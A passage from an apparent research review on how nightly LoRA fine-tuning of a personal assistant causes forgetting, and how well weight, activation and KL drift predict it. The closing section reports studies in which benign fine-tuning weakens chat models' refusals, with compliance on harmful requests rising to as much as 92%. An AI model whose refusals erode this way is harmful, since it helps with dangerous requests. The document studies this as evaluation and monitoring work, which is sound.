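Training on the first language caused nearly half of the shared adapter's final drift on maths and almost two thirds of its drift on code. After that, drift on code rose slightly every round with both kinds of adapter, while drift on maths went up and down. The memory table's drift levelled off after the first language.

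In all three runs, later rounds partly undid earlier ones. The final drift on maths was 97% for the shared adapter, 64% for the merged adapters and 26% for the memory table. If each round's change had been orthogonal to the others, it would have been 130%, 101% and 69%. So the table's low drift came mostly from cancellation. Each round moved the activations a fair distance, and the next moved them most of the way back. Even the adapters drifted less than a random walk would have, which is somewhat better than one would expect from the theory for abilities that the training doesn't exercise.

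Wu concludes that the table's effect on the base model is bounded and that LoRA's effect keeps accumulating. Seven rounds are limited evidence for either claim, and the merged adapters' drift on maths was lower after seven languages than after four.

The flat curve may also depend on the choice of tasks. Maths problems in English rarely contain the same pairs and triples of tokens as Navajo verbs, so the model rarely looks up the rows that training changed. Training on all seven languages changed only 0.21% of the table. Wu didn't test the effect of changing rows that most prompts use. Ines writes in English, so a nightly program would keep rewriting the rows for phrases like "of the", which the model looks up for almost every English prompt.

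The memory table also learned less. Right after training on Northern Sami, it got 13 of 64 test words right, against 32 for the shared adapter and 31 for the merged one. For Navajo it got 6, against 23 for each of the others. At the end of the sequence, accuracy over all seven languages was 57% for the table, 66% for the shared adapter and 69% for the merged adapters. The table's accuracy on earlier languages fell by only 7 points on average, against 12 for the shared adapter, but it had less accuracy to lose. Its loss on those languages rose as much as the shared adapter's. Wu attributes this rise to rows that several languages use, including those for the standard wording around every prompt. The three runs weren't matched for size. Training on each language changed about 16 million values in the table, while a full adapter has 2.79 billion, and this difference may explain some of the table's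 weaker learning.

### Large drift with lower loss

Representation drift measures how much activations have changed, and the change can be an improvement. The shared adapter moved the maths activations by 97%, but its loss on the reference solutions fell from 0.89 to 0.79. On code, the drift was less than half as large, and the loss rose from 0.20 to 0.28.

The results change again when the model has to write its own solutions. The base model solved 55.5% of the maths problems, the shared adapter 25.0% and the merged adapters 73.4%. Almost all of this difference comes from how often the model ended with an answer that the marking program could read. The base model gave a readable answer to 72 of the 128 problems, and 71 of those were right. The shared adapter gave 32, all of them right, and the merged adapters gave 95, of which 94 were right.

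Training on one-word answers may have disrupted how the model finishes long ones, although that doesn't explain why the merged adapters improved. We also can't conclude that its mathematical ability was intact, because the problems it fails to answer may be the hardest ones for it. Either way, a user who asks for a calculation and gets no usable answer is worse off, and neither the drift nor the loss would have revealed the problem.

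Wu used one random seed and one task order. The shared and merged runs follow the same procedure until the second language, so the difference between them after the first gives a rough estimate of the noise. Their maths losses at that point were 0.75 and 0.78. The gap between them at the end is smaller than this, so the final difference in maths loss between the two methods is probably noise.

Wu also ran the sequence on an older model, Llama-3-8B, after adding an empty lookup table to it. The methods ranked in the same order, with drift on maths of 69% for the shared adapter, 39% for the merged adapters and 5% for the table. But the maths loss rose slightly with both kinds of adapter, so its fall in the main experiment isn't a general effect of LoRA. On both models, how much the model forgot a language tracked its drift on that language's prompts, not the general drift measured on maths.

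### LoRA against full fine-tuning

Wu didn't test full fine-tuning, so the experiment can't show whether LoRA limits the damage. The best-known evidence that it does is *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), in which Dan Biderman and colleagues trained models on code and maths with both methods and found that LoRA learned less of the new material but also forgot less of what the models could already do.

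Results from 2025 differ on whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning. *GeRe* (2025) trained a model on 15 tasks in sequence, and LoRA preserved general abilities much better than full fine-tuning did, though it learned slightly less when the model trained on all the tasks together. These adapters were tiny, covering only two kinds of attention matrix and 0.042% of the weights. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) put adapters on all the attention and linear layers, and LoRA forgot about as much as full fine-tuning. The paper attributes this to base models already being able to translate, so they need to change less than they would for code or maths. The adapters' wider coverage could be another reason.

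Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, argue that the result of the 2024 comparison depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Biderman and colleagues had compared LoRA and full fine-tuning at the rate where each learned best. Liu and colleagues instead tried a range of rates and plotted how much each checkpoint saved during training had learned against how much it had forgotten. At a lower rate, full fine-tuning also learns less and forgets less. For every LoRA checkpoint of the small model GPT-2, there was a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. The same was true of Llama-2-7B trained on maths. Full fine-tuning had this advantage only when it used the same optimiser as the model's original training.

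Han, Song and Park (2026) report figures that support this in *A Deafening Silence*, although they were studying something else. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 40 million tokens of Korean text, and measured learning as the fall in loss on Korean and forgetting as the rise in loss on English and code.

| Training | Learning rate | Forgetting | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.0001 | 0.629 | 0.376 |
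| Full fine-tuning | 0.00003 | 0.137 | 0.319 |
| LoRA, output head frozen | 0.001 | 0.121 | 0.233 |
| LoRA, output head trained too | 0.001 | 2.820 | 0.194 |

LoRA with a frozen head reduces forgetting by 81% compared with the first row. Compared with the second row, it reduces forgetting by only 12% and learns 27% less. Full fine-tuning at an even lower learning rate of 0.000003 forgot almost nothing and learned 0.147, so a rate between that and the second row's would probably match LoRA's learning with less forgetting.

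These comparisons cover a single round of training. The most striking result in LoRA's favour over a sequence of tasks comes from *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026). Pandey trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on four classification tasks in turn. Full fine-tuning lost an average of 19.9 points on the earlier tasks, while LoRA lost 0.6.

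But full fine-tuning still finished with higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5% for LoRA. Adding back the accuracy each method lost gives its average just after learning each task, about 79% for full fine-tuning and 60% for LoRA. Always giving the most common answer would also score about 60% on these four tasks, so LoRA seems to have learned very little that it could forget.

A longer run with six tasks supports the same conclusion. LoRA lost 36–37 points on MRPC, a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. They do in about 68% of the test pairs, so a model that switched from always answering yes to always answering no would lose 37 points. Pandey used the same learning rate for LoRA and full fine-tuning, but in the Korean experiment LoRA learned best at ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning.

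Ahmad, Zheng and Cao (2026), in *On Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Decomposition-Based Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, chose a separate learning rate for each method. They trained image classifiers on four tasks in turn. On the smaller model, LoRA at rank 8 lost 15 points of accuracy per earlier task and full fine-tuning lost 7. On the larger model, LoRA lost 2 and full fine-tuning again lost 7. So even with the same methods, rank and tasks, whether LoRA forgets more than full fine-tuning can depend on the model.

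A provider can still prefer LoRA for Ines because it takes little compute to train and little space to store. The claim that LoRA also protects the base model looks weaker than it did in 2024.

### The frozen output head

Some of LoRA's retention may also come from keeping the output head frozen, which is the default in most LoRA training. The head is the last matrix in the model. It has one row of weights per token, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with the final activation $h$. When Han and colleagues trained the head along with the adapter, forgetting rose 23-fold, from 0.121 to 2.820. At that level, the correct English or code token has on average about 6% of its former probability. On a second model, TinyLlama, training the head increased forgetting 16-fold.

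The reason lies in the gradient for a token's row:

$$(p_t-\mathbf{1}[t=y])\,h$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to token $t$, and the bracketed term is 1 if $t$ is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. When the training text is Korean, the token "museum" is never correct, so every step lowers its score a little. The gradients are tiny because $p_t$ is tiny, so one would expect them to do little harm.

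But Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each weight's gradient by its typical size plus a small constant $\epsilon$. If the gradient is always about $10^{-6}$ with the same sign, and $\epsilon$ has its default value of $10^{-8}$, the weight moves by 99% of a full step. The scores of thousands of tokens that never appear in the new text therefore fall steadily. Han and colleagues raised $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ for the head alone, which cuts the movement to about 1% of a full step. This removed 91% of the forgetting caused by training the head, and the model also learned more Korean.

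Freezing the head explains only part of LoRA's retention. As a control, the researchers trained TinyLlama without an adapter but with the head frozen. At the high learning rate used for the adapter, its forgetting was 5.13, against 0.06 for LoRA, so restricting the update to rank 16, the only rank tested, must have helped too. At the ordinary learning rate for full fine-tuning, freezing the head cut forgetting by 47%, from 0.355 to 0.188, and barely reduced learning.

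Korean is an extreme case because it shares few tokens with English or code. When the new data was Alpaca, a set of English instructions, freezing the head removed less than 3% of the forgetting in two models. In a third, which uses the same matrix for input and output, it removed 12%. Ines's chats are much closer to Alpaca than to the Korean data, so most of the damage from them is likely to be outside the head, though a provider should probably still keep the head frozen.

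### The frozen backbone

Pandey proposes that LoRA forgets less because the original weights stay frozen and keep supplying the same features to every task. The evidence is a series of runs that freeze more and more of BERT. Forgetting was 14.8% when training could change the last two of the twelve layers, and 13.2% with the last layer only. It fell to 5.2% when that layer's attention was also frozen, and to 3.1% when only the final classifier could change. With standard LoRA, it was 2.6%. Pandey lists no accuracies for these runs, so, as in the main comparison, the more restricted models may have forgotten less simply because they learned less.

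Wu's results are also hard to reconcile with this explanation. Both kinds of adapter in that experiment left the original matrices untouched, yet the shared adapter still moved the maths activations by 97%. A frozen matrix plus a trained correction produces different features from the matrix alone. The explanation works better for small corrections. Over eight runs of GPT-2, the average similarity between different tasks' activations was 0.997 with LoRA and 0.990 with full fine-tuning, a small but real difference.

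### Rank

If LoRA protects a model by limiting how much can change, models trained at lower ranks should forget less. Steele's synthetic and language tests, described earlier, showed little effect of rank, but a third set, on image tasks, showed a larger one. Forgetting rose by more than half, from 8.6% to 13.5%, when the rank doubled from 4 to 8, and was 12.7% at rank 16. The tests on real data used only three ranks and three to five seeds, so they can't rule out a moderate effect.

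Steele suggests that rank may not matter because adapters use few of the directions they have. An adapter's effective rank measures how evenly its updates spread over different directions, and it equals 1 if a single direction dominates. The gradients of rank-16 adapters had an effective rank of about 1.3. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (Sawada and Goyal, 2026) found a weaker concentration in the finished updates. An adapter of rank 896 had an effective rank of 361, and adapters of higher rank used a smaller share of their rank.

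They then added a term to the training loss that favours spreading the update out. With a suitable weight, this term cut the rank-896 adapter's perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) on Wikipedia text from 19.6 to 14.7. The model also fitted its new data slightly better. Keeping updates narrow therefore did not protect this model from forgetting. Its training data was a shuffled mixture of maths, translation and instructions in Hausa, which resembles a stream of user data more closely than a sequence of tasks does.

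Narula, Sharma and colleagues reported in *Capacity-Gated Forgetting in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (ICML 2026) that rank is the main factor in forgetting. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on questions from the US medical licensing exam, then tested it on 57 school and professional subjects. They describe a threshold where $r/d$ is about 1. Here $r$ is the rank and $d$ is presumably the number of dimensions the new material needs, since a threshold at the model's full width would mean ranks in the thousands. The model forgot all subjects about equally below the threshold, while above it, forgetting depended on how close a subject was to the medical questions. *Investigating and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Medical Knowledge Injection* describes a similar pattern, in which models forgot knowledge close to the new medical content and kept most unrelated knowledge.

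Differences in study design could explain much of the disagreement. Steele measured how much a model forgot of each earlier fine-tuned task and averaged the results. Narula and colleagues measured how much of the base model's knowledge was lost in each subject after a single round of training. If a higher rank concentrated the damage in a few subjects instead of spreading it across all of them, Narula and colleagues would see a large effect, but an average could stay the same.

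Task similarity may be another reason. In Steele's data, forgetting correlated with rank at 0.68 for similar tasks and 0.12 for dissimilar ones. The overlap between a medical exam and subjects such as anatomy is consistent with this explanation, but the real benchmarks supplied only eight to ten pairs of tasks. Settling the question would require training one model at many ranks and scoring it in both ways.

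Other studies also disagree on whether a higher rank increases or reduces forgetting. Ahmad and colleagues found that forgetting fell steadily as the rank rose, which makes sense if a low rank forces successive tasks into the same few directions. *Take Only What You Need* (2024) found that in models that also process images, a higher rank led to more learning but also more forgetting of the original abilities. *Controlled Low-Rank Adaptation with Subspace Regularization for Continued Training* (2024) found that cutting the rank from 32 to 16 or 8 didn't reduce the change in a layer's outputs. Liu and colleagues compared checkpoints across learning rates and found that higher ranks generally gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

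Some of these studies compare ranks after equal amounts of training and others after equal amounts of learning. This choice could reverse the result, because a low-rank adapter that forgets little may have learned little. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) found that an adapter can hold a limited number of facts and that the limit rises with rank. *Provable Forgetting Bounds Drive Capacity Savings* (Barinka, Lanzillotta and colleagues) adds that the rank needed to avoid interference differs between tasks and between layers, so a single rank for the whole model is imprecise. For Ines's assistant, it seems best to choose a rank high enough to hold what she teaches it and to protect against forgetting by other means.

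### What a mixed stream changes

In all the sequences above, the training program is given the start and end of each task. Wu reset the optimiser at each boundary and let the learning rate decay to zero before the next language. The merged adapters benefited most from this, since each was trained on exactly one language. A nightly adapter for Ines might be trained on half a grant application and half a wedding speech. Merging it would preserve the effects of both documents, which could then be subtracted only together.

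The tasks also never conflict. Learning the Albanian plural doesn't change the correct form of a Navajo verb, so one set of weights could in principle get every language right, and any loss on an earlier language counts as forgetting. Ines's instructions from Monday and Friday can conflict, so a model that stops following Monday's instructions hasn't necessarily forgotten them.

Measuring only at boundaries can change which method looks better. *Beyond Endpoint Scores* (2026) compared two ways of keeping a model's facts up to date, a hierarchy of adapters and a single adapter retrained on selected old records. When the single adapter had rank 16, the hierarchy led by 0.069 on the final score, but the single adapter led by 0.025 on the average score over time. At rank 64, the two tied on the final score, and the single adapter led by 0.091 on the average. Ines uses her assistant every day,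 so the average matters more to her than the final score.

Task sequences probably overstate how quickly an assistant trained on a mixed stream would lose habits that its user keeps exercising. Wu's model never saw Northern Sami again after the first round, whereas Ines writes about the museum most weeks, and each new application gives the training another chance to restore the plain style. Her chats don't exercise algebra or refusals, so Wu's maths and code problems are the closer comparison for those.

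## Does distance from the base model predict what is lost?

A provider can compute L2 drift every night from the saved adapters, and output drift from a few hundred prompts. Testing whether Ines's assistant can still do algebra, write Spanish and refuse dangerous requests takes more work, and nobody can list every ability worth testing. If one drift measure reliably predicted forgetting, the provider could track it and run the full tests only when it rose.

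Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, ran the best-known search for a measure that predicts forgetting. They wanted to explain why reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised training, so the measure had to work for both. Testing every candidate on large language models would have taken too much compute, so they used a three-layer network instead. They first trained it on 500 pictures of handwritten digits and 500 of clothes, then on digits alone, and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothes.

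In the digit task, the network only had to get odd or even right, so any even digit was a correct answer for a picture of a 4. Two networks with perfect scores can therefore have very different outputs. Suppose the original network puts 0.2 on each of the five even digits. Training it on data where every even digit is labeled "0" might leave 0.96 on 0 and 0.01 on each of the others. The accuracy is the same, but the KL divergence, with the original network as $p$, is 2.08.

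They varied the training method, learning rate and length of training, which gave about 500 results per method. They then fitted a quadratic curve for each measure. The table shows R², the share of the variation in forgetting that each curve accounts for. They computed all output measures on the new task, the digits.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL, original network as $p$ (forward KL) | 0.96 |
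| KL, trained network as $p$ (reverse KL) | 0.93 |
| Outputs, total variation | 0.80 |
| Weights, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Outputs, L2 | 0.56 |
| Activations, L2 | 0.55 |
| Activations, L1 | 0.52 |
| Weights, L1 | 0.34 |

L1 adds up the absolute weight changes, and the spectral norm measures the size of the change along its largest single direction. Fisher weighting multiplies each squared weight change by an estimate of how strongly that weight affects outputs on the old task. The table doesn't include plain L2 drift, the easiest measure for a provider to compute. It would probably do no better than the Fisher-weighted version, which has extra information about the old task, but that is a guess.

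The 0.58 for Fisher-weighted L2 is lower than expected from the curvature argument, since the weighting is meant to capture the directions that matter. The learning rates differed by a factor of more than 300, so many of the networks may have moved too far for a quadratic approximation to hold.

A measure that scores low in this table may still be useful within one training method. The activation measures did badly partly because reinforcement learning and supervised training followed different curves, and a provider that trains the same way every night needs only one curve.

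The best evidence that KL affects forgetting is an experiment in which Shenfeld and colleagues deliberately changed KL. They worked out which correct labels would keep a small network's outputs closest to the original ones, then trained the network on those labels. It forgot less than any other network at the same accuracy, including those trained by reinforcement learning. So choosing a solution with lower KL reduces forgetting, at least in this small network.

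The evidence is weaker for language models. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on maths, science questions and tool use, and measured forgetting on six general benchmarks. Forward KL predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71. They attribute the lower R² to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. They did not use LoRA, and they report scores for weight and activation changes only for the image network.

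### L2 drift in LoRA training

Zheng, Warichet and colleagues (2026), in *Learning New Facts with QLoRA*, measured the size of LoRA updates correctly, from the product $BA$, and compared it with forgetting. They used QLoRA, which is LoRA on a base model whose weights are stored at lower precision, to teach Qwen3-4B facts about 14 small cities, such as which road is nearest to a given shop. They replaced every name with a code so that the model couldn't already know the answers. After training, they tested the model on five general benchmarks.

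Update size, KL divergence and forgetting all increased with the adapter's rank. At the checkpoints closest to 95% accuracy on reworded questions, the rank-16 adapter answered 93% correctly and kept 90% of the base model's general performance. The rank-64 adapter answered 90% correctly and kept only 39%. Since the rank-64 adapter had learned slightly less, the amount of learning can't explain why it forgot more.

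This is consistent with L2 drift predicting forgetting, but the evidence is weak because it covers only four ranks. Any quantity that increases with rank, such as adapter file size, would put them in the same order. Zheng and colleagues report no correlation coefficient.

Comparing optimisers gives a similar result. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) measured cosine distance, which captures changes in the direction of the weights but not their scale. In full fine-tuning on maths and code, the optimiser Muon moved the weights 5.6 to 7.4 times as far as Adam did by this measure. After the maths training, the model trained with Muon had also forgotten more, although it had learned less. With LoRA, Muon moved the weights only 0.2 to 0.8 times as far as Adam did. Comparing two optimisers can't show how closely forgetting follows distance.

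Nobody seems to have published a correlation between plain L2 drift and forgetting over the course of a single LoRA run, which is what a provider would most like to know. *Bilinear Optimization Divergence* (2026) comes close. It follows Qwen3-8B as it learns to classify Amazon reviews after learning to classify encyclopedia entries. It records the update's drift at 64 points over 625 steps, and tracks what share of that drift is in the directions the earlier task used. By the end, the share was 19% for one common kind of adapter and 0.002% for another that blocks those directions. Two runs with the same L2 drift could therefore differ enormously in how far they move along the directions the old task used. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) plots the other half of the relationship, accuracy on the old and new tasks, over the course of LoRA training on maths.

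A high correlation between drift from the base model and forgetting within one run would be hard to interpret, because both tend to increase over time. Suppose drift rises from 0.1 to 0.4 over four weeks while refusals of harmful requests fall from 98% to 94%. The correlation between drift and refusals is close to −1, but refusals correlate just as well with the date. A better test is whether refusals fall more in the weeks when drift rises more.

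### KL on other data

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also measured forward KL on the new task, using 100 examples for each estimate. Across all its models, methods and datasets, the Pearson correlation between forward KL and forgetting was 0.52. This is equivalent to a linear R² of 0.27, well below the 0.71 above, though that figure came from a quadratic fit.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, found that even the sign of the correlation between KL and forgetting can change. They trained models on 5,000 invented news stories that contradict what the models know, or on 3,226 biomedical documents. For each dataset, they compared several training methods, then correlated per-token KL on the training data with the loss of two older abilities.

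| Model | Ability lost | News stories | Biomedical documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Following instructions | +0.22 | −0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths | +0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Following instructions | +0.51 | −0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths | +0.50 | −0.40 |

Each correlation is based on only six points, so it would have to exceed 0.81 in size to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and none does. The negative values therefore don't show that more KL means less forgetting. But if the true correlation were 0.84, the square root of 0.71, values near −0.5 would be very rare even with six points. Evidently, KL can predict forgetting well in one setting without doing so in another.

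The models forgot less on the biomedical documents, and the resulting narrow range of outcomes could weaken the correlations there. This is probably only part of the explanation, because Llama's instruction-following scores still differed by ten points between training methods.

Padmanabhan and colleagues found that abilities tended to decline more after fine-tuning if they had improved more during post-training, the stage at which developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Across seven abilities, the correlation between improvement and loss was 0.83, 0.98 and 0.94 on three models and 0.56 on a fourth. Instruction following, maths and coding had improved most and usually fell most. A single distance for the whole model can't show which abilities will suffer, because it is the same for all of them. Refusals also come largely from post-training, so a provider has some reason to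 test them early.

### When larger changes do less damage

In one experiment, forgetting fell as KL rose. Hossen, Siddika and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, leave a model's weights frozen and train small edits to its activations. Similar tasks share an edit. When a new task joins, CRAFT trains a copy of the shared edit on it and measures $k$, the KL divergence from the old version on the new task's data. It then mixes the copy into the shared edit with weight

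$$w=\frac{h}{h+k}$$

where $h$ is 0.6. The further the copy has moved, the less of it CRAFT keeps. Over eleven tasks that joined an existing edit, forgetting had a Spearman correlation of −0.65 with KL and +0.65 with the merge weight. (Spearman's correlation compares rankings instead of the values themselves.) These aren't separate findings. The weight always falls as KL rises, so one ranking is the other in reverse.

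The KL here was measured before merging, but users get the merged model. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the update, so merging a copy that has a KL of $k$ with weight $w$ leaves a KL of about $w^2k$. One task reached a KL of 1.83 and got a weight of 0.25, which leaves about 0.11. The tasks that did the most damage had weights from 0.54 to 0.80, and the same formula gives them 0.10 to 0.15. The changes were probably of similar size after merging, so we wouldn't expect KL to rank the damage well. The formula is rough at a KL of 1.83, but it shows that the negative correlation needn't mean that larger changes to the deployed model are safer.

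A provider could run into the same problem. If it shrinks each night's adapter before merging, or rejects the worst adapters, it has to measure the model Ines will use the next morning.

### Measuring on the inputs that matter

All the KL figures so far come from the new task's inputs, while the loss concerns old ones. Hossen and colleagues prove a bound for the old ones. For any score between 0 and 1, the average change on an old task is at most

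$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

where the KL covers complete answers to that task's own prompts, with the earlier model as $p$. If this KL is 0.02, the score can fall by at most 0.1, or ten percentage points. For answers of 200 tokens, that allows an average of only 0.0001 per token, so the guarantee is useful only when the outputs have barely changed. It also matters whether a KL figure is per answer or per token, and *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports both.

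*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a similar bound for reinforcement learning. It adds that keeping KL low on the current task prevents forgetting only when the new data are close enough to the old.

CRAFT also directly compares the two choices of input. Hossen and colleagues forced pairs of tasks to share an edit and measured how much the second damaged the first. On one model, the correlation with the damage was 0.50 for a KL-based distance measured on the first task's prompts and −0.24 for the same distance measured on the second task's prompts. On the other model, the correlations were 0.14 and −0.13, neither significant. The first task's prompts gave better predictions on both models, but not by enough to rely on.

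Wu's seven-language experiment allows the same comparison for activations. Besides the drift on general maths and code, Wu measured how far activations on each language's own test prompts had moved since the model finished learning that language. These averages cover the six languages that were followed by further training, and the last column is the average rise in loss on those languages.

| Method | Drift on maths and code | Drift on learned languages | Rise in loss |
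|---|---|---|---|
| Memory table | 21% | 39% | 0.305 |
| Shared adapter | 68% | 38% | 0.300 |
| Merged adapters | 50% | 30% | 0.157 |

Drift on the languages' own prompts ranks the methods correctly by how much their loss rises, but general drift does not. Over all 18 combinations of language and method, the Spearman correlation between drift on the languages' own prompts and the rise in loss was 0.85. On Llama-3-8B, it was 0.71.

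Wu also proves why such a relationship should exist. When the output head stays frozen, the average loss on a task can change by at most

$$\sqrt2\,\|U\|\,D$$

where $\|U\|$ is the spectral norm of the head and $D$ is the root-mean-square size of the activation change on that task's inputs. Drift on other inputs can't replace $D$ unless both kinds of input move alike.

The 0.85 correlation depends partly on two of the six languages, Northern Sami and Navajo. These were the hardest to learn and came first in the sequence, so they had the most later training to disturb them. They also had most of the largest drifts and losses. Without them, the correlation in Wu's figures falls to 0.50 over the remaining 12 combinations. The measure is better at separating badly damaged lessons from the rest than at ranking the mild cases.

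The result holds for LoRA, with a correlation of 0.80 across the two kinds of adapter when the memory table is left out. But leaving it out also removes most of the evidence against general drift as a predictor, because the shared adapter had both more general drift and more forgetting than the merged adapters. The same is true on Llama. General drift fails to predict forgetting in this experiment because of the memory table, which changes the model in an unusual place. Two kinds of adapter are too few to show whether general drift would predict forgetting for LoRA alone.

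An experiment on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, shows that the kind of internal change matters too. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned CLIP on satellite images and measured how widely its attention spread. Full fine-tuning increased the spread by 0.99% and LoRA by 0.98%, but the fully fine-tuned model kept 41% of its accuracy on a general image test and the LoRA model kept 86%. The paper concludes that representation drift predicts such losses better than attention spread does.

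### Why the results differ

For small updates, most of these findings can fit together. Write the update as $\delta$. Its KL on any set of inputs is approximately $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$, where the Fisher matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the outputs on those inputs are to each change in the weights. So

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{old}}\approx c\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{new}},\qquad c=\frac{\delta^\top F_{\text{old}}\,\delta}{\delta^\top F_{\text{new}}\,\delta}$$

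If $c$ is about the same in every run, ranking the runs by KL on the new task also ranks them by how much they changed on the old one. Shenfeld and colleagues trained their image network in different ways while keeping both tasks fixed. The near-perfect fit suggests that $c$ didn't vary much across those runs.

In a user stream, the new data change every night, and $c$ can change with them. Suppose training on Ines's wedding speech produces a KL of 0.5 on that day's chats, and training on her budget work the next night produces 0.1. If $c$ for algebra is 0.1 on the first night and 2 on the second, the KL on algebra prompts is 0.05 after the speech and 0.2 after the budget work, so the second night changes the model more on algebra despite the smaller KL on that day's chats.

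Changing the training method can also change $c$, because different methods move the weights in different directions. This may have happened when Padmanabhan and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, rephrased text and other variants on the biomedical documents. In CRAFT, the merge weight adds another step between the measured change and the deployed one. Wu's memory table is an extreme case of a small change on general inputs and a large one on learned tasks.

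KL from the base model doesn't show whether a change is for the worse, even when it is measured on the right inputs. A model that gets better at algebra also moves away from the base model, as Wu's shared adapter did on maths.

### What a provider could infer

L2 drift is most useful for catching a faulty run. If the norm of a night's update is usually 0.01 and suddenly jumps to 0.2, somebody should check the data and the learning rate before releasing the update. A small total drift doesn't show that little was forgotten, because distance from the base model can't measure the loss of lessons the base model never had. If the provider deleted all of Ines's adapters, L2 drift would be zero, but the assistant would have forgotten everything she had taught it.

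KL on the day's chats measures how much the assistant has changed on the kind of work Ines did that day, including the changes she asked for. The provider could use it to choose between two updates trained on the same chats. If the assistant writes plain prose equally well with either, the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues support choosing the one with lower KL, but they don't justify comparing Tuesday's KL with Friday's.

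For an earlier lesson, the provider should measure drift from the checkpoint at which the assistant had just learned it. On Monday night, the provider could save the final activations for 64 prompts that call for plain prose. At 4,096 two-byte values per prompt, these take up about half a megabyte, and the provider doesn't have to keep the old model. If drift on these prompts later grows much faster than drift on the prompts for other lessons, the provider should retest plain prose first. But the activations may also have moved because Ines changed her mind on Friday, and no drift measure can distinguish that from forgetting.

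For refusals and other behaviour from the base model, KL on a fixed set of prompts can reveal a change before a pass-or-fail test does. In the earlier example of a refusal that weakens a little every night, the KL from the base model has risen to 0.07 after 110 updates, and the provider has another 110 nights before the answer changes. The provider would still have to check the probabilities, because KL would also rise if the model had become more likely to refuse.

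## Behavioural tests: refusals, values and agreement with the user after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning Ines's assistant on grant applications can leave its mathematics scores steady but make it answer requests it used to refuse. Only direct tests of refusals, opinions and agreement with the user would reveal such changes. Nearly all published tests examine a model after a single round of fine-tuning. A few follow it through three rounds, and nobody seems to have followed one real user's adapter for months.

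### Refusals after one update

In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. They suggested that the model might forget its safety training, or that fine-tuning might shift the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm.

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured refusals in 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. They trained most of them with LoRA at rank 16, on 1,600 examples from one of five datasets. Three of the datasets (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca) contain varied instructions with helpful answers, and the other two contain school maths problems and medical exam questions. They counted refusals as weakened if the model complied with at least 10 percentage points more of the harmful requests than before fine-tuning.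 This happened in 84 versions, 81 of which were trained on the instruction datasets. The table shows the share of harmful requests that four of the models complied with before and after LoRA training.

| Model | Before | After instructions | After maths or medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 21.9–28.1% |
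| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 0.3–1.0% |

Ines's chats look much more like Alpaca than like a medical exam. The damage also came early in the runs that weakened refusals, where compliance rose by 9 of its eventual 22 points within the first 200 examples. A nightly program that writes twenty practice conversations per lesson, like the one by Dennis and colleagues, would reach 200 examples after ten lessons.

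Full fine-tuning on the same three instruction datasets did more damage than LoRA, raising Llama's compliance to 54–84% and Qwen3-8B's to 41–71%. This favours LoRA, but the comparison used one learning rate for each method and didn't match how much the models had learned.

To test whether the models had forgotten which requests are harmful, Cao and colleagues fitted a probe on each released model. The probe is a simple classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether a request is harmful. They then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of the harmful requests. At the last token before the reply, the separation shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in versions whose refusals had weakened, and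 to 87% in versions whose refusals had not weakened.

So the model keeps the information, but its state just before it starts to reply changes. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of refusals as catastrophic forgetting, which is fair in the broad sense that a behaviour has gone, but the model still has the distinction behind that behaviour. Cao and colleagues don't show that the change in state causes the weaker refusals. Fine-tuning disturbs the state at that point whatever the data, and a probe for the length of the request also became less accurate there.

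The probe could still be a useful nightly check because it needs only one pass per request and no written replies. Among versions of the same model, harmful compliance tended to rise more when less separation remained before the reply (Spearman correlation −0.69 to −0.93). The scale differs between models, so a provider would have to calibrate the probe on its own model.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found less damage. They trained four small models with LoRA for five passes through data with checkable answers, such as maths and multiple-choice science. Harmful replies generally became more common in the first two passes and then less common. By the end, both 8B models were close to where they had started, and only the smallest model was worse on average.

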